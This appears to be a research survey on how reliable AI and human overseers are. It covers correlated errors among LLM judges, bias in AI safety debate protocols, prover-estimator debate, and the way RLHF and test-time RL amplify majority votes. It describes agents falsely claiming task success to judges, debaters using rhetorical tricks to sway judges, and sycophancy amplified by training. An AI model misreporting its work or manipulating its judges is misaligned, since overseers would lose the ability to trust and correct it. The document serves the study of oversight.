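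On research reports, the same model gained 0.3 points from nine votes. Most of the models' gains came within the first three to five votes. By then, the random variation had largely cancelled out and the consistent mistakes remained.

### When the errors point the same way

A correlation doesn't measure whether judges are too strict or too lenient, so an overseer has to count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did so for 27 models that judged whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer or phone. The test had 1,019 recorded attempts, of which 43% had succeeded. Three people labelled each attempt independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The models saw the agent's stated reasoning, its actions and the last five screens.

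The most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task. It made up two thirds of all errors, and models from every family tended to make it. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one overall, and about two to one among the strongest judges. A few models were more prone to wrong rejections, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which rejected 19% of successful attempts and accepted 13% of failed ones.

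Judges probably make the same mistakes because they trust the agent's own account. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's written reasoning and actions, 23% of verdicts changed, compared with 5–7% when they changed which screens the judge saw. Some of those smaller changes are noise, since running the same judge twice with random sampling changed 6–9% of verdicts. An agent that announces success after failing can therefore mislead many judges at once. On 284 especially difficult attempts, many of them failures of this kind, the best judge was right 69.7% of the time and the average judge 52%. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-30B caught only 1.5% of the failures.

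A majority vote of the top three judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone, while three independent judges of the same accuracy would have gained six or seven points. Sun and colleagues also report that at least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of attempts. For yes-or-no questions, this is little evidence of the judges' accuracy, because a pool with one judge that always accepts and one that always rejects would score 100%.

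AI judges also share a tendency to take a side when the evidence is mixed. In the tests described earlier, a majority vote of three judges did this slightly more often than a single judge on a dataset of real claims, but not on a dataset built by joining supporting and opposing sources. The judges had no label for conflicting evidence, which forced many of the errors.

When *Cherry-pick Override* gave the judges that label, the panel still took a side on 28 of the 150 real claims with conflicting evidence. Complete votes exist for 27 of these errors. In 14, all three judges took the same side because of a bias they shared. In the other 13, the majority overruled one judge that had correctly declined to take a side.

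In a separate test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 44 claims with conflicting evidence. When asked afresh whether the evidence pointed both ways, it said yes for 29 of them and quoted passages from each side, so overlooking the opposing evidence doesn't fully explain why it took sides.

The overseer's own instructions can push every judge in one direction. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models mark 600 answers to difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect. With a minimal prompt, 81% of the judges' errors were wrong acceptances. With a long, detailed prompt the figure was 52%, and nine of the ten models became stricter. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the shift. (The study took the judges' own verdict as the truth whenever at least 90% of its 60 combinations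 of model and settings agreed, so it can't detect an error that nearly all of them share.)

### When panels have helped

Other studies support panels. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga and colleagues proposed replacing a single large judge with a panel of smaller models from different families. They found that the panel agreed better with human judgements, showed less bias towards its own members' answers and cost much less. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* compared its panel with the best individual judge, and it describes the earlier work as a comparison with the average one.

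The two findings can both be true. On MNLI, the nine-judge panel beat its average member by 4.5 points and its best member by 0.2. An overseer with no labelled data can't know which judge is best, so the average is the fairer comparison for them. Someone who can test the judges on a few hundred labelled items may do as well or better by using only the judge that scores highest.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had their ten models rate about 500 sentences for positive or negative sentiment and about 500 for toxicity, using several prompts and rating scales. They measured a judge's bias as the average gap between its ratings and people's ratings of the same sentences. Groups of three different models had 37% less bias than the average single judge on sentiment and 35% less on toxicity.

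This works because some models rate too high and others too low, so their biases partly cancel. If the biases of different models were unrelated, and as likely to be high as low, combining three would remove about 42% of the typical bias. The measured reductions were close to that. When all three judges used the same prompt and scale, the reductions were only 28% and 19%, which fits the finding that a shared prompt pushes judges' ratings in the same direction.

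The gains are small in absolute terms. On a seven-point scale, the average bias fell from about 0.07 to 0.04 for sentiment and from 0.16 to 0.10 for toxicity. These figures are based on average ratings over a whole set of sentences. A panel can have almost no average bias while its judges still make the same mistakes on particular items, and the nine-judge study measured these shared mistakes.

There is also some evidence that stronger models' errors overlap less. Peng and colleagues compared the mistakes of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 when each checked work against written criteria. The average overlap was 16% for research reports and 21% for coding. If overlap means the mistakes two models shared as a percentage of all the mistakes either made, independent judges who are each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by about 5%. At that error rate, the reported figures would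 correspond to a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3, clearly above zero but lower than the 0.39 in the nine-judge study. The tasks differ, so this does not establish that newer models are more independent.

The three models also differed in how strict they were. On coding, GPT-5.4 was strict and the other two were lenient. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was lenient and Claude Opus 4.7 was the strict one. A mixed panel can balance these tendencies, but an overseer would have to recheck the balance for each kind of work.

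### Judging and combining safety evidence

AI judges are still poor at some of the judgements that matter most for safety. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between the safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

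With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, so the best model's result is at the edge of what luck could produce, and a score slightly below 50% may be chance. But if a model really does prefer the worse proposal on some kinds of pairs, taking the majority of its repeated votes will pick the worse proposal even more consistently.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* addresses the further step of combining many pieces of safety evidence into one overall assessment. If the pieces share errors, treating them as independent makes the assessment overconfident. Aksu's work gives a way to calculate how overconfident. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, and a safe model is four times as likely to pass a check as an unsafe one. One pass raises the odds that the model is safe to 4 to 1, or 80%.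 If five checks are independent, each pass multiplies the odds by four, so five passes raise them to 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%.

If all five checks rely on the same evidence and have the same blind spot, the second to fifth passes add nothing. The odds that the model is safe are still 4 to 1, which leaves a 20% chance that it is unsafe. Five passes from independent checks would look identical, so to tell the difference, the person combining the evidence has to know how the checks work and where they have failed together before.

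## Can a small bias tip a debate verdict?

A small bias can tip a debate verdict when the judge is nearly undecided, because the judge has to name one winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) using debates between two models to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Someone who can't find the flaw in an answer may still recognise it when a rival model points it out.

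In the debate game, two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. This verdict is the training reward, with one model's gain equal to the other's loss, so each model learns to say whatever raises its chance of winning. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

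"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two models debating where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bali would win if the debate ended there. The first model then says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The likely winner changes with each statement, so the debate should continue until one side has no reply likely to change the judge's mind.

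In theory, a short debate can settle a question too big for the judge to check directly. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some huge number. She also has to say how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob names that half. They keep halving until they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues show that a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

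The proof assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes. With human judges, the method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say only experiments can test.

A judge who is 51% convinced by one side gives the same verdict as a judge who is 99% convinced, so the models get the same rewards in both cases. If a bias lowers each judge's confidence in that side by two percentage points, the judge at 99% still picks the same winner, but the judge at 51% switches and the whole reward goes to the other model.

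Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict people's verdicts and letting it judge most debates. If people share a bias, that model would probably learn it and apply it to every debate it judges.

### How rhetoric moved human judges

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University tested whether rhetorical tricks can change people's verdicts. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each gave three speeches, first presenting facts, then making its accusation, and finally rebutting the other side. Neither could invent evidence. The judges had not read the story, so they knew only what the debaters told them.

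The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit one of four biases. To exploit anchoring, the debater kept returning to the facts from its opening speech. To exploit verbosity, it used more words and added a supporting reason. The third manipulation relied on a logical fallacy, such as a false choice between two options, and the fourth used legal or technical jargon that added no information. The researchers applied each manipulation to each side in two versions, so each story had 16 manipulated debates. Each story also had one debate without a manipulation, for a total of 68 debates across all stories.

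Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the real culprit. They chose the side that spoke first 66.9% of the time when that side used a trick, and 49.7% of the time when the other side did. Half of this gap, 8.6 percentage points, is the estimated push towards the side using the trick (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The tricks appeared equally often on the true and the false side, so a preference for the true side cannot explain the push.

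The estimates for the individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant alone, which is unsurprising with only about 75 participants per trick. All four estimates were in the same direction, but the study doesn't establish which trick works best, or whether each one works at all.

The researchers had also screened the tricks by first having six language models judge every debate. They kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one model towards the side with the trick and moved none away, and they rewrote the rest. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the effect of a typical first attempt at manipulation. However, training selects tricks in a similar way, since a model rewarded for winning will repeat whatever wins.

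In the debates without any trick, 70.8% of participants chose the first side. Only 72 people judged those debates, so that figure could easily be off by ten points in either direction. The gap between the two manipulated conditions is more reliable than comparisons with this baseline, which suggest that a trick did nothing for the first speaker and gained the second speaker 21 points.

Speaking order may be another source of bias. Participants were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the second pair may have been harder. By contrast, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found a significant advantage for the second speaker in debates between models. An overseer can't assume that either position is better,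 but can run each debate in both orders.

Participants were poor at noticing the tricks. Of those who judged a manipulated debate, 55% reported some bias, but so did 49% of those who judged a debate without a trick. The 30% who correctly named the side with the trick chose that side less often than other participants did (48% against 63%), but were no better than the others at finding the culprit. Participants with the highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time, so distinguishing a judge who felt 51% sure from one who felt 99% sure would have helped little here.

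The experiment gave a trick to only one side at a time, whereas training would let both models learn the same tricks. A trick that works equally well for true and false answers would mostly add noise and favour neither on average. But a trick would favour false answers if honest debaters have less use for it, as may be true of fallacies. Liu and colleagues told their models which tricks to use, so they did not test whether training would produce them. There is some evidence that debaters adapt to the judge, since the models in the 2025 study tended to defend positions that suited the judge's persona over ones that matched their prior beliefs.

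### From one judge to a panel

Suppose 25 independent judges each pick the right side 55% of the time, and the false side then uses a trick that lowers this by 8.6 points, to 46.4%. The majority's chance of being right falls from 69% to 36%, because near an even split, each one-point change in the judges' individual accuracy changes the majority's accuracy by about four points.

This assumes that every debate is equally hard, but accuracy among participants who explained their choice ranged from 29% to 72% across the four stories. The table shows how a majority of 25 such judges would decide each story, with and without a trick that made each judge 8.6 percentage points more likely to choose the false side.

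| Story | One judge | Majority of 25 | Majority of 25 after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | 72% | 99% | 92% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | 66% | 95% | 77% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | 51% | 54% | 22% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | 29% | 1% | under 0.1% |

The panel's average accuracy over the four stories falls by about 15 points, from 62% to 48%. This is less than twice the loss for a single judge, because only one story is close to an even split.

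On *The Missing Briefcase*, where most judges are wrong, adding judges makes the verdict worse even without a shift. A majority vote would be right 20% of the time with three judges and 9% with nine. These figures assume that the judges err independently, which is fair for strangers who each read about the same story alone, but less so when they all depend on the same two advocates.

In *The Diamond Necklace*, the thief's pointed heels had left marks in the carpet, while the innocent suspect, a colonel, wore a suit with large pockets that could have hidden the necklace. Of the 34 participants who said they relied on physical evidence, 85% named the thief, compared with 25% of the other 16. A debater who draws attention to the pockets can push all the judges in the same direction at once.

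### Overseers who know the AI's answer

Judges can also lean towards an answer before a debate begins. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people checking answers from an AI system they knew was usually right. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants stated how likely they thought each answer was, saw GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

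The model was wrong on a quarter of the questions. On those questions, participants became more confident in its answer when they saw it, and even more confident after researching it. Many said they had found nothing that contradicted the model. They moved less towards its wrong answers than towards its right ones, so the research had some value. But they were right only about 74% of the time, and someone who accepted every answer without checking would have scored 75%.

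Half of the participants also received research questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. These questions made no significant difference to their accuracy. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

Every overseer starts from the same answer, so they all share this bias, and adding overseers would not remove it. Recchia and colleagues note that a debate judge would ideally not know which side the AI system favours. That is difficult if the question is whether the system is safe, because any judge can guess what it will claim.

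Their results are weak evidence about full debates, which they did not test. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people and an older model, participants who read one argument for each answer, without rebuttals, were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only chatted with the model. The model alone scored 75%.

### When judges confer

Some researchers use "debate" for a different procedure, in which several judges read one another's verdicts and reasons and then reconsider their own. This gives judges a chance to correct mistakes before the vote, but it can also spread them.

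Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (*SLMJURY*, June 2026) tested this with small language models that marked answers as correct or incorrect and could see the reference answer. Three judges gave independent verdicts, then criticised one another's reasoning and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided. No group did as well as its best member working alone. Three copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B scored 87.0%, against 87.8% for a single copy. The best group of different models scored 84.5%, 3.3 points below its strongest member.

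Laddha and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no verdict gives judges little to discuss, so a confident but wrong judge can persuade one that was right. They tested only one procedure, on models with at most 14 billion parameters, and warn that other ways of combining verdicts may behave differently.

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had better results in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. They let seven copies of a model confer for up to ten rounds and compared the outcome with a majority vote without discussion. Conferring was more accurate in 15 of 22 comparisons, less accurate in six and equal in one, though most of the differences were small compared with their margins of error. For example, conferring raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 77.8% to 81.8% on LLMBar, a test of judging how well answers follow instructions, but lowered the accuracy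 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 81.8% to 74.0% on the reasoning test BIG-Bench.

Hu and colleagues also prove that judges who confer do better than a majority vote, but the proof assumes that judges who interpret a task in the same way make independent errors. The previous section gives reasons to doubt this assumption.

On one of the tests, the seven judges' initial votes ranged widely in how they split. After two rounds of discussion, the judges were usually either all right or all wrong. By then, the seven votes carry little more information than one, and the final count no longer shows how close the first vote was. If a shared bias tips the first vote to 4–3 for the wrong answer, discussion could lead all seven judges to choose it.

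### Where debate has helped

The first evidence for debate came from a very simple task in a 2018 experiment. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it by revealing pixels. The agents couldn't lie about a pixel they revealed, so this judge had an easier job than someone reading arguments.

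Recchia and colleagues recount that by 2024, several experiments with language models had found that judges do better with a debate than with a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges were also more accurate when the debaters had been trained to win. A fairer comparison is with an adviser that argues for whatever it believes, as a real AI system would. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which human judges using debate or any similar oversight method had done better than judges with that kind of adviser, when the adviser was a frontier model.

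More recent work is closer to how developers would use debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used debate to produce training rewards and found that it helped weak judges. The paper also describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate gave weaker overseers the highest success rate at a given gap in ability, but the success rate fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

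The choice of judge also matters, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports. The paper also found that debate helped more where confidence was lower. Judges near even odds need little evidence to change their minds, so a little rhetoric can sway them too.

The Brown experiment had no group that judged without a debate, so it doesn't conflict with any of this. Debate can improve judgement on average and still leave it open to manipulation. If a debate raised a judge's accuracy from 50% to 60% and a trick then lowered it by 8.6 points, the judge would still be slightly more accurate than without the debate.

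### Prover-estimator debate

In the prime-counting example, Bob can always find the half of the range where Alice's count is wrong. In other debates, he may know that her argument contains a mistake without being able to find it. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but Alice claims that it is. She divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that each interval contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but finding it would require factoring the number, which neither of them can do. If Bob has to choose one interval to challenge, he will almost certainly choose one that contains no factor and lose.

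Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, reduce it by asking Bob for probabilities instead of a challenge. Their protocol, in the version of July 2026, works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches her answer.
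2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and lists subclaims that would settle the question.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random using Bob's probabilities and works out which answer it implies. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction that Alice named, she gains the difference and Bob loses it. If it differs in the other direction, she pays him.
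5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim with higher stakes.
6. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim, and the protocol compares Bob's probability with that judgement.

For example, suppose Bob gives the answer "yes" a probability of 0.9, but his probabilities for the subclaims imply only 0.6. If Alice says 0.9 is too high, she gains 0.3 times the stake on average.

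Suppose Alice splits the possible factors into ten intervals, only one of which contains a factor. Bob can say that exactly one of her ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and her conclusion a 0% chance. Alice can't tell which subclaim is false either, so the one she picks is probably true, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that interval into ten again, his estimate for the next subclaim she picks is probably off by about one point. Alice earns very little because she can't point to a large error.

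### Stable and unstable arguments

Bob could use the same reply against an honest argument. Suppose a true conclusion depends on 100 steps, all of them correct. Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong and that he doesn't know which. He then gives each step a 99% chance of being right, which is only one percentage point too low, but he rejects the conclusion entirely. To beat him, Alice needs an argument that small errors in its parts can't overturn.

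Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property $\rho$-stability. Let $z$ be the true answers to the subclaims and $M(z)$ the conclusion that follows from them. Now let $z'$ be a randomly altered set of answers, in which each individual answer differs from the truth with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$ and every such way of altering the answers,

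$$\Pr\bigl[M(z')\neq M(z)\bigr]\le\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

They illustrate this with a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective, where the question is whether most studies do. Overturning the majority would mean reversing a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the positive ones. If someone reverses a random quarter of the positive studies, each positive study changes with probability $\varepsilon=\tfrac14$, but the majority always disappears, so the conclusion changes with probability $1=4\varepsilon$. No other way of altering the studies makes the conclusion more likely to change for the same $\varepsilon$, so $\rho=4$.

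The same reasoning works for other majorities. If a share $s$ of many studies is positive, with $s$ above one half, then

$$\rho=\frac{s}{s-\tfrac12}.$$

The denominator is the margin, so $\rho$ grows as the margin shrinks. With 90% of studies positive, $\rho$ is 2.25, but with 52% it is 26. For the 100-step argument, which fails if a single step is false, $\rho$ is 100. Stability therefore requires that the conclusion not be close to flipping.

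Instability also slows training. The number of debates a developer must run before the rewards carry a useful signal grows roughly as $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of levels. With three levels, that is on the order of 64 debates if $\rho=4$ and 17,600 if $\rho=26$.

The protocol needs stable arguments to be useful, but not to be safe. If Alice's answer is wrong, a suitable Bob can keep her rewards low on average, whether or not her argument is stable. If her answer is right but she has no stable argument for it, she also loses, so the overseer misses a true answer but does not accept a false one. This is safe only if the overseer treats the result as "not established". For example, if the protocol rejects a true warning that a system is dangerous, the rejection is not evidence that the system is safe.

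An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others). The corrected definition limits the change in each subclaim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the paper's authors, found and fixed the mistake.

By the corrected theorem, a good enough Bob exists and needs only moderately more computation than Alice. The proof doesn't give a practical way to build him, because its construction uses the true answers. His computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per level, so Alice can list only a few at a time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work.

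### Does rewarding a probability remove the threshold?

A simpler change would be to let the judge of an ordinary debate report a probability for each model, and to split the reward in those proportions. The reward for a single debate would then have no jump at 50%, so a judge who moved from 51% to 49% would shift 2% of the reward instead of all of it.

Rewarding debaters by the judge's reported probability does not remove the bias. Training favours whichever behaviour earns more on average, so if a misleading argument earns 0.52 and an honest one earns 0.50, enough training will still favour the misleading one. The threshold is now the point where the two earn the same, and a bias of a few points can decide which earns more. The reported probability also has to reflect how likely the judge is to be right, but in the Brown experiment people's confidence did not predict whether they were right.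 And anyone who acts on the answer still has to accept or reject it.

In prover-estimator debate, people judge one small claim at the end instead of the whole question. If they are biased about such claims, the estimator will do best by predicting their biased verdicts, and its estimates for the larger claims will have to be consistent with those predictions. Stability limits the growth of the bias to a factor of $\rho$ per level. With $\rho=4$ and three levels, a one-point bias at the bottom could still grow to 64 points at the top, but only if the errors combined in the most damaging way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems for future protocols to address.

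Moving the threshold from the whole case to the final claims helps if those claims are easy to judge. In one example, a long software dispute comes down to which version of a library is installed, and nearly every judge who checked would give the same answer. But if a dispute comes down to whether marks in a carpet are stronger evidence than a colonel's large pockets, judges may be as divided about that claim as they were about the whole case.

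## What happens when models are trained or ranked on majority verdicts?

Training on people's votes can turn a narrow majority preference into a much stronger preference in the model. Many developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In the standard mathematical description, 55% support for an answer can lead the trained model to give it 88% of the time. If a bias lowers support to 45%, that rate falls to 12%.

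### From votes to behaviour

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, set out the steps. A starting model writes two answers to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. From many such votes, the developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability $p$ of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

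$$p=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The developer then trains the model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the old ones. It discourages the model from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. If training finds the best possible trade-off, the new probability $\pi$ of each answer is proportional to its starting probability $\pi_0$ times $e^{r/\beta}$. Dividing the result for A by the result for B gives

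$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\,e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The trained model's odds of giving one answer over another equal its starting odds multiplied by the vote odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive an equivalent result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* and note that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1.

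This has the same algebraic form as King's seat-vote formula, including the version for several parties that Voteview gives, with the power $1/\beta$ in place of responsiveness and the starting odds in place of partisan bias. The parallel is an inference and does not seem to appear in either literature. In the table, the middle columns assume equal starting odds. The last column shows how much support an answer needs to become the more common one if the starting model favoured the other by four to one.

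| Penalty $\beta$ | Responsiveness | Given at 51% support | Given at 55% support | Given at 45% support | Support needed to overcome 4-to-1 starting odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 51% | 55% | 45% | 80% |
| 1/3 (the cube law) | 3 | 53% | 65% | 35% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 60% | 88% | 12% | 53.5% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 98% | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | 50.3% |

A weaker penalty gives the voters' biases more influence relative to the starting model's preferences. At $\beta=0.1$, it takes only 3.5 percentage points of the vote to offset a four-to-one disadvantage in the starting model.

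A bias that raters share can carry over into the rewards. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces how this affects the trained model. A bias that adds $\Delta r$ to the difference in reward between two answers multiplies the model's odds of giving the favored answer over the other by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty in training. Near an even split, a bias of three percentage points in the raters' preferences adds about 0.12 to the difference, so at $\beta=0.1$ the odds more than triple. The size of the effect in real RLHF systems is still unknown.

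Real training only approximates the formula. The reward model is often trained on a single vote for each pair, so it must estimate support from votes on similar answers, and its estimates may become overconfident. Xiao and colleagues suggest that $\beta$ may partly correct the scale of such rewards. Developers may also stop training before the model reaches the optimum. The 88% therefore describes an ideal case, and a real model with the same $\beta$ could respond much less steeply, or more steeply.

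The two-answer formula can also mislead when many answers share a trait. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a case in which every answer with the trait earns a reward of 1, while answers without it usually earn 0 but occasionally earn much more. Suppose half of the starting model's answers have the trait, and 1% of the answers without it earn 5. With $\beta=1$, training raises the share with the trait slightly, to 52%. Weakening the penalty to $\beta=0.5$ instead cuts the share to 3%, because the few answers that earn 5 come to dominate.

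### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues introduced the term *preference collapse* for the case where a trained model practically ignores a minority's preferences. In their main example, the collapse comes from the starting model rather than the voters. If that model almost never gives a particular answer, even strong support for the answer may not make it common after training.

Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of answers from two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting model usually gave one answer nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. This is weak evidence that models drop minority opinions, because the probabilities are for particular strings of words rather than the views they express. A long answer is less probable than a short one even when both express the same view, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that length explains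 part of the pattern.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses the same term for training with no penalty. The model then does best by always giving the highest-scoring answer, even if only a 51% majority prefers it. This is the winner-take-all limit of the seat-vote curve.

With a realistic penalty, the result can be almost as extreme. Slocum and colleagues calculate that at $\beta=0.1$, an answer with 80% support would appear 99.9999% of the time. They propose splitting the penalty into two parts, one that rewards variety (with strength $\alpha$) and one that keeps the model close to its starting point (with strength $\beta$). This raises the vote odds to the power $1/\alpha$, so a developer can choose the steepness separately from $\beta$. With $\alpha=1$ and no preference in the starting model, answers appear in proportion to their support.

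In their experiments, however, a setting between the standard method and full proportionality worked best. This may be because much of the disagreement between raters, who differed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset, is noise. Favouring the majority filters out some of the random errors, as it does on a jury. Proportionality makes more sense for questions of taste or politics than for questions with a right answer.

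Xiao and colleagues had earlier tried a penalty that also rewards variety. This penalty reduced the mismatch between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's by about 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

### Training on a model's own majority answer

*Test-time reinforcement learning* (2025) trains a model on its own votes rather than human ones. The model answers each problem many times, its most common answer becomes the label, and training rewards the answers that match. If the model is right in 60% of its attempts, the majority is usually right, and training can push the 60% towards 100%. If it is right in 40% and the other attempts agree on one wrong answer, training can push the 40% towards zero. Each round's verdict changes the votes in the next, much as each layer of a layered election chooses the voters for the layer above.

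Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of wrong labels. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or a limited sample may happen to produce a majority for a different answer. As with any jury, more votes fix only the second problem. Without outside information, there is no way to tell whether a firm majority is right.

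Wang and colleagues tested the standard method with five models on six sets of questions. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 combinations and fell in four, and training collapsed before the end in the other three. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 40.3% to 57.4% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, while a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. All seven failures came from the three smallest general-purpose models. The models trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers, so the gains may not carry over to new problems.

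Overall accuracy can hide losses on individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked each problem through training for three models on two sets of mathematics problems. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably. Accuracy fell on 21.6% of the problems that were solvable at first, while the models learned to solve only 0.7% that they could not solve before.

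This comparison makes the method look worse than it is. A problem counts as learned only if the model goes from failing it to solving it, so a rise from 60% to 100% doesn't count, but the losses include partial declines. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8% of the problems, yet its overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so it must still have solved some of those problems at least some of the time. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8%, probably because it already solved about three quarters of the problems reliably.

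Among the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the right answer won about 58% of the majority votes early in training and almost none in the last third. Lin and colleagues chose these problems because they ended badly, so some decline was inevitable, but the early figure shows that the model's most common answer had often been right at first.

Common training algorithms can make a weak majority more influential than a strong one. They scale rewards within each group of attempts, so they reinforce rare successes more strongly. Under the usual scaling, each winning attempt is reinforced four times as strongly when the winning answer has 20% of the votes as when it has 80%. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore rewards a majority answer only when its share is large and well ahead of the next answer's. This removes doubtful labels but still rewards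 a wrong answer that wins by a wide margin.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder. Its method gives more weight to answers that pass a check with an external tool. The check adds evidence that the model's own votes lack, which a stricter threshold would not do. Lin and colleagues instead made several changes to the rewards, including reducing them when the majority answer kept changing and keeping a small reward for popular minority answers. With these changes, the share of problems on which Llama-3.2-3B got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%.

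### How few votes can change first place

A ranking contains a threshold verdict for every pair of models, because any lead in score places one above the other. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and sorts the models by score.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the winner. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking.

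| Ranking | Judges | Total votes | Removals that change first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) |
| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) |
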